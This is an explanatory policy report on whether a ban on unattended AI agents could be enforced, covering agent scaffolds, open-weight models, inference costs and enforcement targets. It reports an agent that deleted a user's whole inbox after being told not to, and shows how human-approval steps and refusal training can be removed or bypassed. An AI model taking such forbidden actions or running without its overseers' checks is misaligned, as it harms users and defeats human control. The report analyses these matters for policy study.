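# Can Fully Autonomous AI Agents Be Banned? Cheap Scaffolds, Open Weights and the Targets of Enforcement

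## What would a ban on fully autonomous agents forbid, and what would make it enforceable?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send an email or place an order itself, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies began marketing agents heavily at the end of 2024, and businesses now use them to answer customers, process documents and write software. Some researchers have argued that nobody should build agents that run entirely outside human control. Whether a government could enforce such a ban depends on exactly what it forbids and who supplies each part of an agent.

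A ban would have to supply its own definition of "agent." Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research literature and found no standard one. Leading companies also stress different things. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program could fit one description better than the other.

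### The parts of an agent

Suppose the owner of a small online pottery shop wants a program to handle email and orders. The program is built around a model, a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) fixed by training. A computer uses these numbers to turn one piece of text into another. The model cannot open an inbox by itself, so the owner also needs a scaffold, the software that feeds the model input, runs the actions it chooses and returns the results. The scaffold gives the model tools, which are functions it can call. The shop's agent has four: read the inbox, send a message, look up an order and issue a refund.

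Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a mug arrived broken. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, passes the email to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to refund $18, and the scaffold issues the refund. Finally, the model drafts an apology, the scaffold sends it, and the model signals that the job is finished. This cycle is called the agent loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. They use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory around it, but a single download, such as the open-source OpenClaw, often contains both,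 so "scaffold" here covers both.

Reid and colleagues add that the software running the loop may include approval checkpoints. If the shop's scaffold has a checkpoint before refunds, the program waits until the owner clicks "yes". If it has none, the loop runs all night while the owner sleeps. From here on, a "fully autonomous" agent means an unattended agent, one whose loop runs without a human approving its steps.

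The pottery shop's agent is the work of several people. The developer trained and released the model. A scaffold author, quite possibly a volunteer, wrote the program around it. The shop owner is the deployer (or "operator" in some laws), who starts the agent and gives it a task, a mailbox and access to money. Any of them can affect whether a human approves the agent's steps, but the deployer usually makes the final decision.

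How much the developer can do about that depends on how it released the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers run by the developer or a licensed host, which could refuse any of the shop's requests. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Switching between the two kinds of model requires little change to the scaffold. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, also offers a free scaffold library called *smolagents*. In its documentation, the examples for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a downloaded Llama model differ in the two lines that load and name the model.

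### The call not to build them

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a prohibition in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They reviewed agent products and research, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under headings such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users cede control. The table shows their code for each of the five levels on their autonomy scale, with shop examples added here for illustration.

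| Level | Code | Who is in control | In the pottery shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human | The model drafts a reply and the owner reads it |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Human decides how each function works, system decides when it runs | The model sorts mail into complaints and sales |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Human decides what functions run, system decides how | The model picks the order lookup and fills in the number |
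| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Human decides what functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how | The model works through the broken-mug complaint with the four tools |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System | The model writes and runs a new program to compare stock with the courier's records |

The fourth and fifth rows differ by a line or two of code. The snippets are schematic, and each function name stands for a good deal of software, but the change to a working scaffold can be about as small. The deployer keeps the same loop and adds one tool, which runs whatever program the model writes.

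Mitchell and colleagues draw the line there because of what the developer can control. At the first four levels, the developer controls what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that can write and execute new code can breach security in ways no developer foresaw, and perhaps override the controls meant to stop it. This is a reason to consider fully autonomous agents dangerous, but an inspector could not use it to find one.

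The latest version of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, from October 2025, closes by recommending wide adoption of agent levels, better mechanisms for human control, and new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits. It names no enforcing body, no penalty and no way of detecting a violation. On policy, it calls for control frameworks and cites Cihon's *Chilling autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper, which argues that existing law on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already gives policymakers tools to steer agents towards human oversight, though this falls well short of a ban. A position paper about what people should build doesn't need to cover enforcement, but anyone who wants to turn the position into law would have to add it.

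The test for full autonomy is also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues define it as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". An ordinary coding agent writes a script, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, so it arguably meets the first half of that definition even when a programmer approves every command. Their scale is adapted from one that Hugging Face published, and the version in *What are agents?* gives "Code Agents" its highest rating, three stars. The same Hugging Face page recommends the technique because code lets a model express actions more flexibly than a fixed list of tool calls. (Mitchell and Ghosh both gave Hugging Face as their affiliation in a 2026 paper.) The ban's scope therefore depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. If a sealed-off test environment counts as a constraint, most coding agents may fall outside the definition,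 and if it doesn't, the ban would cover a large part of current software work.

The test also misses some agents that run unattended. The pottery shop's agent has four fixed tools and never writes code, so it could issue refunds all night with nobody watching and still count as a multi-step agent on this scale, one level below the prohibited one. A ban on self-written code would therefore catch different programs than a ban on unattended running.

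### Autonomy as a setting

The working definition used here is closer to the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that this is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at level 2 a collaborator, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

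Feng and colleagues illustrate this by taking one agent and one request, for a study of the economic impact of generative AI, through all five of their levels. The model and tools, which include code execution, stay the same throughout. So an agent that could pass Mitchell and colleagues' test for full autonomy might sit at Feng and colleagues' level 1, where the user decides every move. The scheme has had some uptake. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort their own agents by risk, adopts the five levels unchanged.

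This mostly makes enforcement harder. If the same model with the same tools can run at level 1 or level 5, nobody can tell by examining the model whether a violation is under way. Reading the scaffold's code helps a little, but in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a preliminary check because it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. They propose certificates instead. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it acts at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or the environment changed.

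Under the suggested way of measuring the level, evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help and class it as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise they add user involvement step by step until it does. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how much user involvement its deployer has chosen. As models improve, more agents would therefore test at level 5, including those whose owners approve every refund.

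Level 4 raises a different difficulty because the loop runs unattended between approvals. A legislature would have to decide how many steps an agent may take before a human checks its work. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would base regulation on something similar, measuring risk by the sequence of actions an agent takes on its own rather than by the computing power behind it. Regulators could at least count the steps, provided that somebody keeps accurate logs.

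An owner who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day without reading complies, on paper, with a ban on unattended agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together evidence that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It lists ways to detect this, such as planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, or checking whether review times fall while approval rates hold steady. Both require access to the deployer's records. Without it, an outsider cannot distinguish a diligent reviewer from an inattentive one, or from a script that clicks "yes" automatically.

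### What enforcement has to do

Suppose a legislature settles all this and forbids unattended agents. To enforce the ban, authorities would have to manage four tasks.

Enforcers must first detect the agent, which is hard from outside because an email from the pottery shop looks the same whether the owner wrote it, approved it or never saw it. They must then attribute the agent to someone. The shop has a name and a bank account, but an agent on a server rented under a false name may not be traceable to anyone. They must also penalise the person responsible or stop the agent, and doing one doesn't always achieve the other. A bank can freeze an account without knowing who is behind it, and a court can fine a deployer whose agent is still running on a machine abroad. Finally, they must ensure that evading these three steps takes more money, skill or effort than most people will put in.

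The usual way to think about how these fit together comes from the economics of crime, where Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, is the classic source. In its simplest form, a person complies with the ban when

pF + c > b

Here p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, c is the cost of evading the ban, and b is the benefit of breaking it. A violator's expected penalty is pF.

Suppose approving the agent's steps takes up time worth $6,000 a year to the shop owner, so b is $6,000. The fine is $20,000, the chance of being caught in a year is 10 per cent, and concealing the agent costs $500. Then pF + c is $2,000 + $500 = $2,500, which is less than $6,000, so an owner who considers only the money runs the agent unattended. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 30 per cent, the sum becomes $6,500 and the owner complies. Tripling the fine to $60,000 also brings the sum to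 $6,500 and costs the state much less, but it works only if a pottery shop can pay $60,000. Large fines can't make a ban effective when hardly anyone is caught breaking it. With p at 1 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $550,000.

The terms also affect one another. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can spend money to lower their chance of being caught, and showed that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one, because a bigger fine makes it worth spending more on hiding. So p has to mean the chance of catching someone who is trying to avoid it, which may be far lower than the rate at which inspectors find careless shopkeepers. Stopping an agent reduces b instead. If the bank cuts the agent off after a week, the owner gets a week's benefit rather than a year's.

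The condition is crude because it assumes that people decide purely on money. Plenty of shop owners would obey the law because it is the law, though a fraudster with a b in the millions would not. But the condition does show how open weights make a ban harder to enforce. With a closed model, an owner who wants to escape the developer's controls has to find another model, and that trouble is part of c. If a good enough substitute is free to download, c may shrink to the price of a computer and an afternoon's work, and p also falls because no developer sees the requests.

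A ban could apply to the people who supply the agent's parts instead of the shop owner. Or it could apply to the access points, which are the services an agent must go through to have any effect.

| Target | For the pottery shop | What a ban could require |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The company that trained the model | Restrict unattended use, or keep the weights private |
| Scaffold authors | Whoever wrote the program that runs the loop | Build in approval steps, or stop publishing |
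| Deployers | The shop owner | Approve the agent's steps and keep records, or pay a penalty |
| Cloud and hosting providers | The firm that rents out the server | Verify who customers are (a know-your-customer rule) and shut violators down |
| Payment systems | The bank and card processor behind the refunds | Block payments that no human authorised |
| Websites and identity services | The courier's site, the email provider | Admit only agents with an identifier, a credential showing which agent is acting and who answers for it |

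## How little does it take to run a model unattended?

The loop behind the broken-mug refund fits in eleven lines. This version, in simplified Python, includes a step at which the shop owner approves each action:

```
 1  history = [instructions, task]
 2  while True:
 3      reply = model(history)
 4      history.append(reply)
 5      if reply.finished:
 6          break
 7      if ask_owner and not owner_approves(reply.action):
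 8          history.append("The owner refused this action.")
 9          continue
10      result = run(reply.action)
11      history.append(result)
```

`history` holds all the text the model receives, starting with its instructions and the customer's email. Lines 7 to 9 are the approval checkpoint. If the owner refuses an action, the scaffold records the refusal and calls the model again. The other lines are the agent loop.

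To run the agent unattended, a deployer can delete lines 7 to 9 or, if the scaffold has that setting, change `ask_owner` to `False`. Neither requires changing the model or the tools. Working scaffolds need more code than this, for instance to retry dropped connections or shorten a history that has grown too long for the model, but most of that code is the same whether or not a human is watching.

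### A hundred lines of Python

The best-known minimal scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-agent team from Princeton and Stanford released in 2025. The team puts its core at about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more for connecting to a model and running commands. It gives the model one tool, a command shell, which is a text interface for operating a computer. With a shell, a model can edit files, install software, contact websites and run programs it has just written. Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit this last ability, which comes with the scaffold's only tool. The scaffold works with almost any model, closed or open-weight, and a few lines of Python start it on a task. Gulati (2025), who read the code, writes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that other agent frameworks do something similar.

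The SWE-agent team tested its scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real open-source software. The agent receives the code and a description of the bug, and automated tests check its repair. In 2025 the team reported that mini-SWE-agent resolved 65 per cent of the bugs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70 per cent for the same model in its own unpublished scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent later resolved more than 74 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

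Those scores are now out of date. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and current models solve most of it. Even in 2025, the five-point gap was weak evidence for Anthropic's scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up on this benchmark differed by up to six points.

### What elaborate scaffolds add

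Liu and Han wanted to know whether a change of scaffold moves the score more than simply running the same scaffold again. They put seven models through mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The last two come with long instructions, special tools for handling files, and automatic shortening of the history. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, against about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

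The extra material made very little difference to accuracy. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the four models that attempted them, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 percentage points apart, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had rated as at least an hour's work, Liu and Han found that changing the scaffold changed the result between pass and fail on a median of 13 per cent of tasks. Rerunning with nothing changed also altered the result on 13 per cent, and changing the model altered it on 26 per cent.

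There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight or nine points, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit a length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on a newer set of 642 programming tasks. It tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds with more tools, OpenCode and Pi.

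| Open-weight model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in results, the choice of model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. The model's share was small partly because all three models are good. The best system in the study, the closed model Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4 per cent of tasks. Kimi K3, in a hundred-line scaffold, came within two percentage points of it using only parts that anyone can download. The gap was wider on the 51 hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 88 per cent and Claude Opus 5 solved 98 per cent.

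Programming tasks with a 50-minute limit are weak evidence about agents that work for a day. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, tested something closer to that case in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's bare loop in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, about what a coin toss would give. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in a METR scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. METR suggests that the commercial products may offer little advantage here because people mostly use them interactively, checking in as the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. Both models are about a year old, but the later studies do not contradict the result.

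The case that scaffolds matter rests more on cost and on how agents fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each scaffold had its own typical failure, such as idling until time ran out, and the same failures appeared with both models. They conclude that the pairing of model and scaffold determines what an agent costs, how long it takes and how much oversight it needs. A badly connected scaffold can also greatly lower a good model's score. Liu and Han cite a case in which the score rose from 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark to 73.4 per cent with a full one. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026, but it had upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits together, so how much the scaffold contributed is unknown.

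So a deployer needs a competent scaffold, and competent ones are free. Once a deployer has one, the model matters far more. *DeepSWE*, a benchmark from Datacurve, consists of 113 long programming tasks, and Epoch AI notes that every model on the benchmark's leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent. In May 2026 the scores ranged from 5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 70 per cent for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an earlier relative of Kimi K3, scored 24 per cent. A deployer could go from the bottom of that range to the top by changing the model's name in the program and paying more.

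### An agent that stays on

mini-SWE-agent stops when its task is done. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, first made the idea of a model pursuing a goal in a loop widely popular, but the program that brought permanently running agents to people who don't write software is OpenClaw. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as a weekend project in November 2025. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe how such agents work. Reduced to its outline, the design puts a second loop around the first:

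```
while True:
    event = wait_for_message_or_timer()
    history = [instructions, memory, skills, event]
    run_agent_loop(history)
```

A component called the gateway waits in the background on the deployer's computer. It connects the agent to more than twenty messaging services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*). The pottery shop's owner could text the agent from a phone as if it were an employee.

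The timer lets the agent start work without a message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation page, the gateway wakes the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The deployer can leave a checklist in a text file, with entries such as "look for complaints nobody has answered", and the model goes through it each time it wakes. Other developers have copied the feature or arrived at it separately. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents one for its Hermes agent, with an example that checks on running software every ten minutes.

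A language model retains nothing between wake-ups, so the scaffold has to keep its instructions and memory. OpenClaw does this with plain text files. One describes the agent's personality and rules of behaviour, another accumulates what it has learned, and the scaffold loads both into the model's input. Skills extend what the agent can do. Each is a set of written instructions for a kind of job, sometimes with programs attached. The shop owner might install one for booking courier collections. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's own marketplace had more than 40,000 skills by April 2026.

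None of these parts makes the model more capable or requires the model developer's cooperation beyond ordinary access. The deployer doesn't have to switch human approval off either, since according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page, commands run on the deployer's computer without approval prompts by default, a 

setting called "YOLO". A deployer who wants prompts has to tighten the settings. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* describes an intermediate option, in which an automatic reviewer clears low-risk commands and refers the rest to a human. OpenClaw's developers recommend it for businesses but add, "We are not forcing that switch yet." Prompts don't guarantee human review, either. Li and colleagues report a Microsoft assessment that most users had set OpenClaw to "allow always" for convenience.

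Adoption was very fast, although the two usual figures measure different things. Pirch and colleagues report more than 360,000 GitHub stars as of May 2026. GitHub keeps that count, and a star is a click by someone with an account, much like a bookmark. Starring a program is separate from installing it, so the count could be higher or lower than the number of people who installed it.

Li and colleagues take the other figure, about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, from reports of live checks in late March 2026. Such checks look for machines that respond to outside connections as an OpenClaw gateway would. They come closer to counting running agents, but they can include abandoned and experimental copies. They also miss many properly installed copies, because by default the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An inspector who relied on these scans would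 mostly find deployers who had exposed their agents by mistake.

### A month's bill

The software costs nothing, so the main running expense is inference, the computation a model performs to produce each reply. Hosts charge by the token, at different rates for what the model reads and what it writes. Because the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step, long jobs become expensive faster than their length suggests. If a job takes n steps, the fixed instructions and tool descriptions come to P tokens, and each step adds h tokens to the history, then the model reads

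nP + h × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and it can outweigh everything a scaffold author saves by keeping P small. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code 104. If every step added 1,000 tokens, mini-SWE-agent would read about 10.0 million tokens and Claude Code about 7.1 million, despite instructions twenty times as long. In the experiment, too, the lightest scaffold used the most tokens with this model. Hosts soften the effect by charging less for text that the model has recently read: 3 per cent of the full rate in this case, though 29 per cent for another model in the study.

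An agent that wakes every 30 minutes does so 1,440 times in a 30-day month. Most of the time the shop's inbox holds nothing urgent. Suppose that on a quiet wake-up the model takes one step and reads 8,000 tokens, of which 7,000 are instructions and tool descriptions (about what OpenCode sends) and 1,000 are the checklist and new mail. At that rate it reads 11.5 million tokens a month, which costs $11.52 if the host charges $1 per million. The short replies add little. If the scaffold also sent 100,000 tokens of old conversation each time, the monthly cost at the same price would be $155.52 before any discount. OpenClaw has settings that avoid this by starting each wake-up with a fresh history and leaving out some of the files.

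Liu and Han's measurements give actual costs for a busy agent at the vendors' list prices, if every wake-up involved as much work as one of the 45 hardest software repairs. Such jobs can take millions of tokens. Dan and colleagues measured 2.6 million per solved task for Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, which would come to 3.7 billion over 1,440 solved tasks. The table compares Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is priced at its predecessor's rates and comes from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. Both ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the conversion assumes seven yuan to the dollar.

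| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one attempt | $0.39 | 0.35 yuan ($0.05) |
| 1,440 attempts | $562 | 504 yuan ($72) |
| Successful repairs out of 45 | 37 | 21 and 20 in two runs |
| Cost per successful repair | $0.47 | $0.11 |

A pottery shop would pay much less than this, since answering an email about a mug takes far less work than an hour of engineering. But even the heavier workload costs less than a part-time employee, and with the cheaper model it costs about as much as a phone contract. A deployer who downloads an open-weight model can pay for hardware and electricity instead of the host's charges.

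Requiring the owner's approval hardly changes the bill, because the model reads and writes about the same number of tokens whether or not somebody clicks "yes" between steps. Leaving the agent alone saves the owner time, worth $6,000 a year in the earlier example, and the owner can start saving it on the first day.

### What remains expensive

Starting an unattended agent is cheap, but getting one reliable enough to leave alone is harder. If the shop's wake-ups were as demanding as the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a system that succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time would still fail about nine times in 1,440, and one at 97.5 per cent would fail 36 times. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at its rate on the hardest repairs, would fail several hundred times. Emails are easier than software repairs, but no automated tests check them, so a refund to the wrong customer might go unnoticed until the accounts failed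 to balance. A deployer who stands to lose from such mistakes may find the better model worth the extra $490 a month.

Scaffolding also matters more here than the benchmark scores suggest. Ying and colleagues recount a case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's entire email inbox after being told not to delete any emails. While the agent was working through a very long thread, the scaffold automatically compressed the history to fit and dropped the user's instruction. A stronger model would not have seen the instruction either. Careful scaffold authors can guard against this, for example by keeping such rules out of the text that gets compressed or by withholding the delete function. But a deployer who is careless, or who doesn't mind damage to other people, can run an agent without these safeguards.

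A regulator is unlikely to be able to make scaffolds scarce. A competent programmer or a current model can write the basic loop in an afternoon. Li and colleagues classify more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw, several of which appeared within two weeks of OpenClaw becoming famous. Better scaffolds are also easy to get, since OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are free to download.

Capable models are a more promising target for enforcement because few companies can train them, and the developer of a closed model can refuse a customer. That control matters most where closed models are clearly ahead, as on the hardest tasks in Dan and colleagues' study. It matters much less for running a shop, which Kimi K3 could probably do.

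A regulator could also restrict inference, since models need hardware to run and most deployers rent it. But a higher price for inference would affect owners who approve every refund as much as those who leave the agent unattended. To discourage only unattended use, a host or developer would have to know which customers had deleted the approval step in lines 7 to 9.

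## What can no longer be controlled once a model's weights are public?

The developer of a closed model is well placed to look for missing approval steps, because every step of an agent built on the model goes through the developer's servers or a licensed host's. This routing gives the developer several powers over agents it didn't build, nearly all of which depend on the model staying on those servers.

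| What the developer can do | With a closed model | Once the shop has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The model declines, or a filter on the server blocks the reply | There is no filter, and the shop can alter the model so that it complies |
| Log activity | The developer can record every step, including a reply every few seconds all night | Requests never reach the developer |
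| Close the account | The agent stops at its next step | There is no account |
| Change the model | Every agent using it gets the new version | The shop can keep the old version |
| Switch the model off | Every agent using it stops | The shop's copy keeps running |

Anthropic used the last of these powers in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced that complying meant disabling both models for all customers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned two weeks later. A shop anywhere whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model in the meantime. But Anthropic's other models still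 worked, so the owner could have restarted the agent by changing the model's name in the scaffold. Stopping the agent itself would require every developer with a good enough model to turn the owner away.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers need control over access to monitor use, ban users or withdraw a model, and that releasing the weights permanently ends this control. A developer can delete its own copy of the files, but other people can go on sharing theirs. It can also attach conditions to the licence, but it would have to find a violator before it could sue.

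The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). It is hard to see how a developer could also reduce a model's ability to work unattended, since much of what customers want from a model is that it can work through a long job without help.

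### How far open models trail closed ones

The loss of control would matter less if open-weight models were much worse than closed ones. Using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it looked back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient, because the open model had to outscore the older one in only 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher central estimate, the gap grew to six months.

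The gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the index doesn't include some of their lead.

Other measurements point to a gap of four to eight months. They include tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later findings listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

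| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Several | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

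The averages hide large differences between tasks. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading closed models in one evaluator's tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack on a well-guarded company.

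For a ban, whether an open-weight model is good enough for the job matters more than how far it trails closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Closed developers still have leverage over deployers who need more capable models, but if open releases continue, they can expect to lose it on any particular task within months.

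A deployer may be able to narrow the gap without waiting. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules aimed at models depend on closed models keeping a lead, and that extra computation at the time of use can erode that lead. It cites a four-billion-parameter open model that matched considerably larger reasoning models by combining many attempts at a problem. The deployer has to pay for the extra attempts but doesn't need anyone's permission to make them.

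### What it takes to run one

The hardware has to hold the weights in fast memory. The amount, in bytes, is roughly

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the official weights, which use about four bits per parameter and so take up about 1,400 gigabytes. The best consumer graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. The table applies the same formula to two other models, assuming four bits per parameter throughout and taking Inkling's size from Tunguz (2026). The server has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

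| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | Part of one server |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One good gaming card |

In practice a model needs somewhat more memory than this, because it also has to keep track of the text it is working on.

If each server processor rents for $3 an hour, two servers with 16 processors between them would cost $34,560 for a 30-day month (16 × $3 × 720 hours). Buying replies from a host is far cheaper, because a host spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token hacking test at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at the Opus price, $34,560 buys about 41 billion tokens. The heaviest workload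 considered earlier, 1,440 difficult software repairs a month, used 3.7 billion. A pottery shop running its own copy of Kimi K3 would be paying for machines that sat idle nearly all the time.

Small models don't need servers and can run on a gaming computer that someone may already own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year or less. On its 2026 index, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in February 2026 scores 144.9, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025, scores 144.7. The uncertainty is several points either way, and Qwen's score is for a version that Alibaba hosts, so a compressed copy at home might do a little worse. Still, a shop owner with a gaming computer can now run something close to what the best-funded companies were selling in August 2025.

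### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with an attack. Once the weights are public, a deployer can alter the model, and AISI says this kind of training is often easy to reverse. Outsiders can't alter a closed model, though they can try to prompt it into complying.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes a test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Overall, the models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Two models are a small sample, and such alterations can also make a model less competent. But the article reports that people have removed the safeguards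 from large open-weight models within days of release, and that the technique has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

When Kimi K3's weights came out on July 27, 2026, it was unknown whether the model would resist the same treatment. An attacker might not need to try it, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) when AISI and CAISI tested it before the release. Moonshot's own service also puts a filter in front of Kimi K3, but the outside host in Agarwal's audit ran the same model without one.

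These safeguards concern harmful requests, which don't include refunding a customer for a broken mug. A developer could train a model to stop and ask before spending money, but an owner with the weights could train that behavior out. An owner could also have the scaffold answer "yes" automatically, which works even on closed models. So the loss of safeguards makes unattended agents more dangerous when criminals use them, but makes little difference to how easily a shop can evade a ban.

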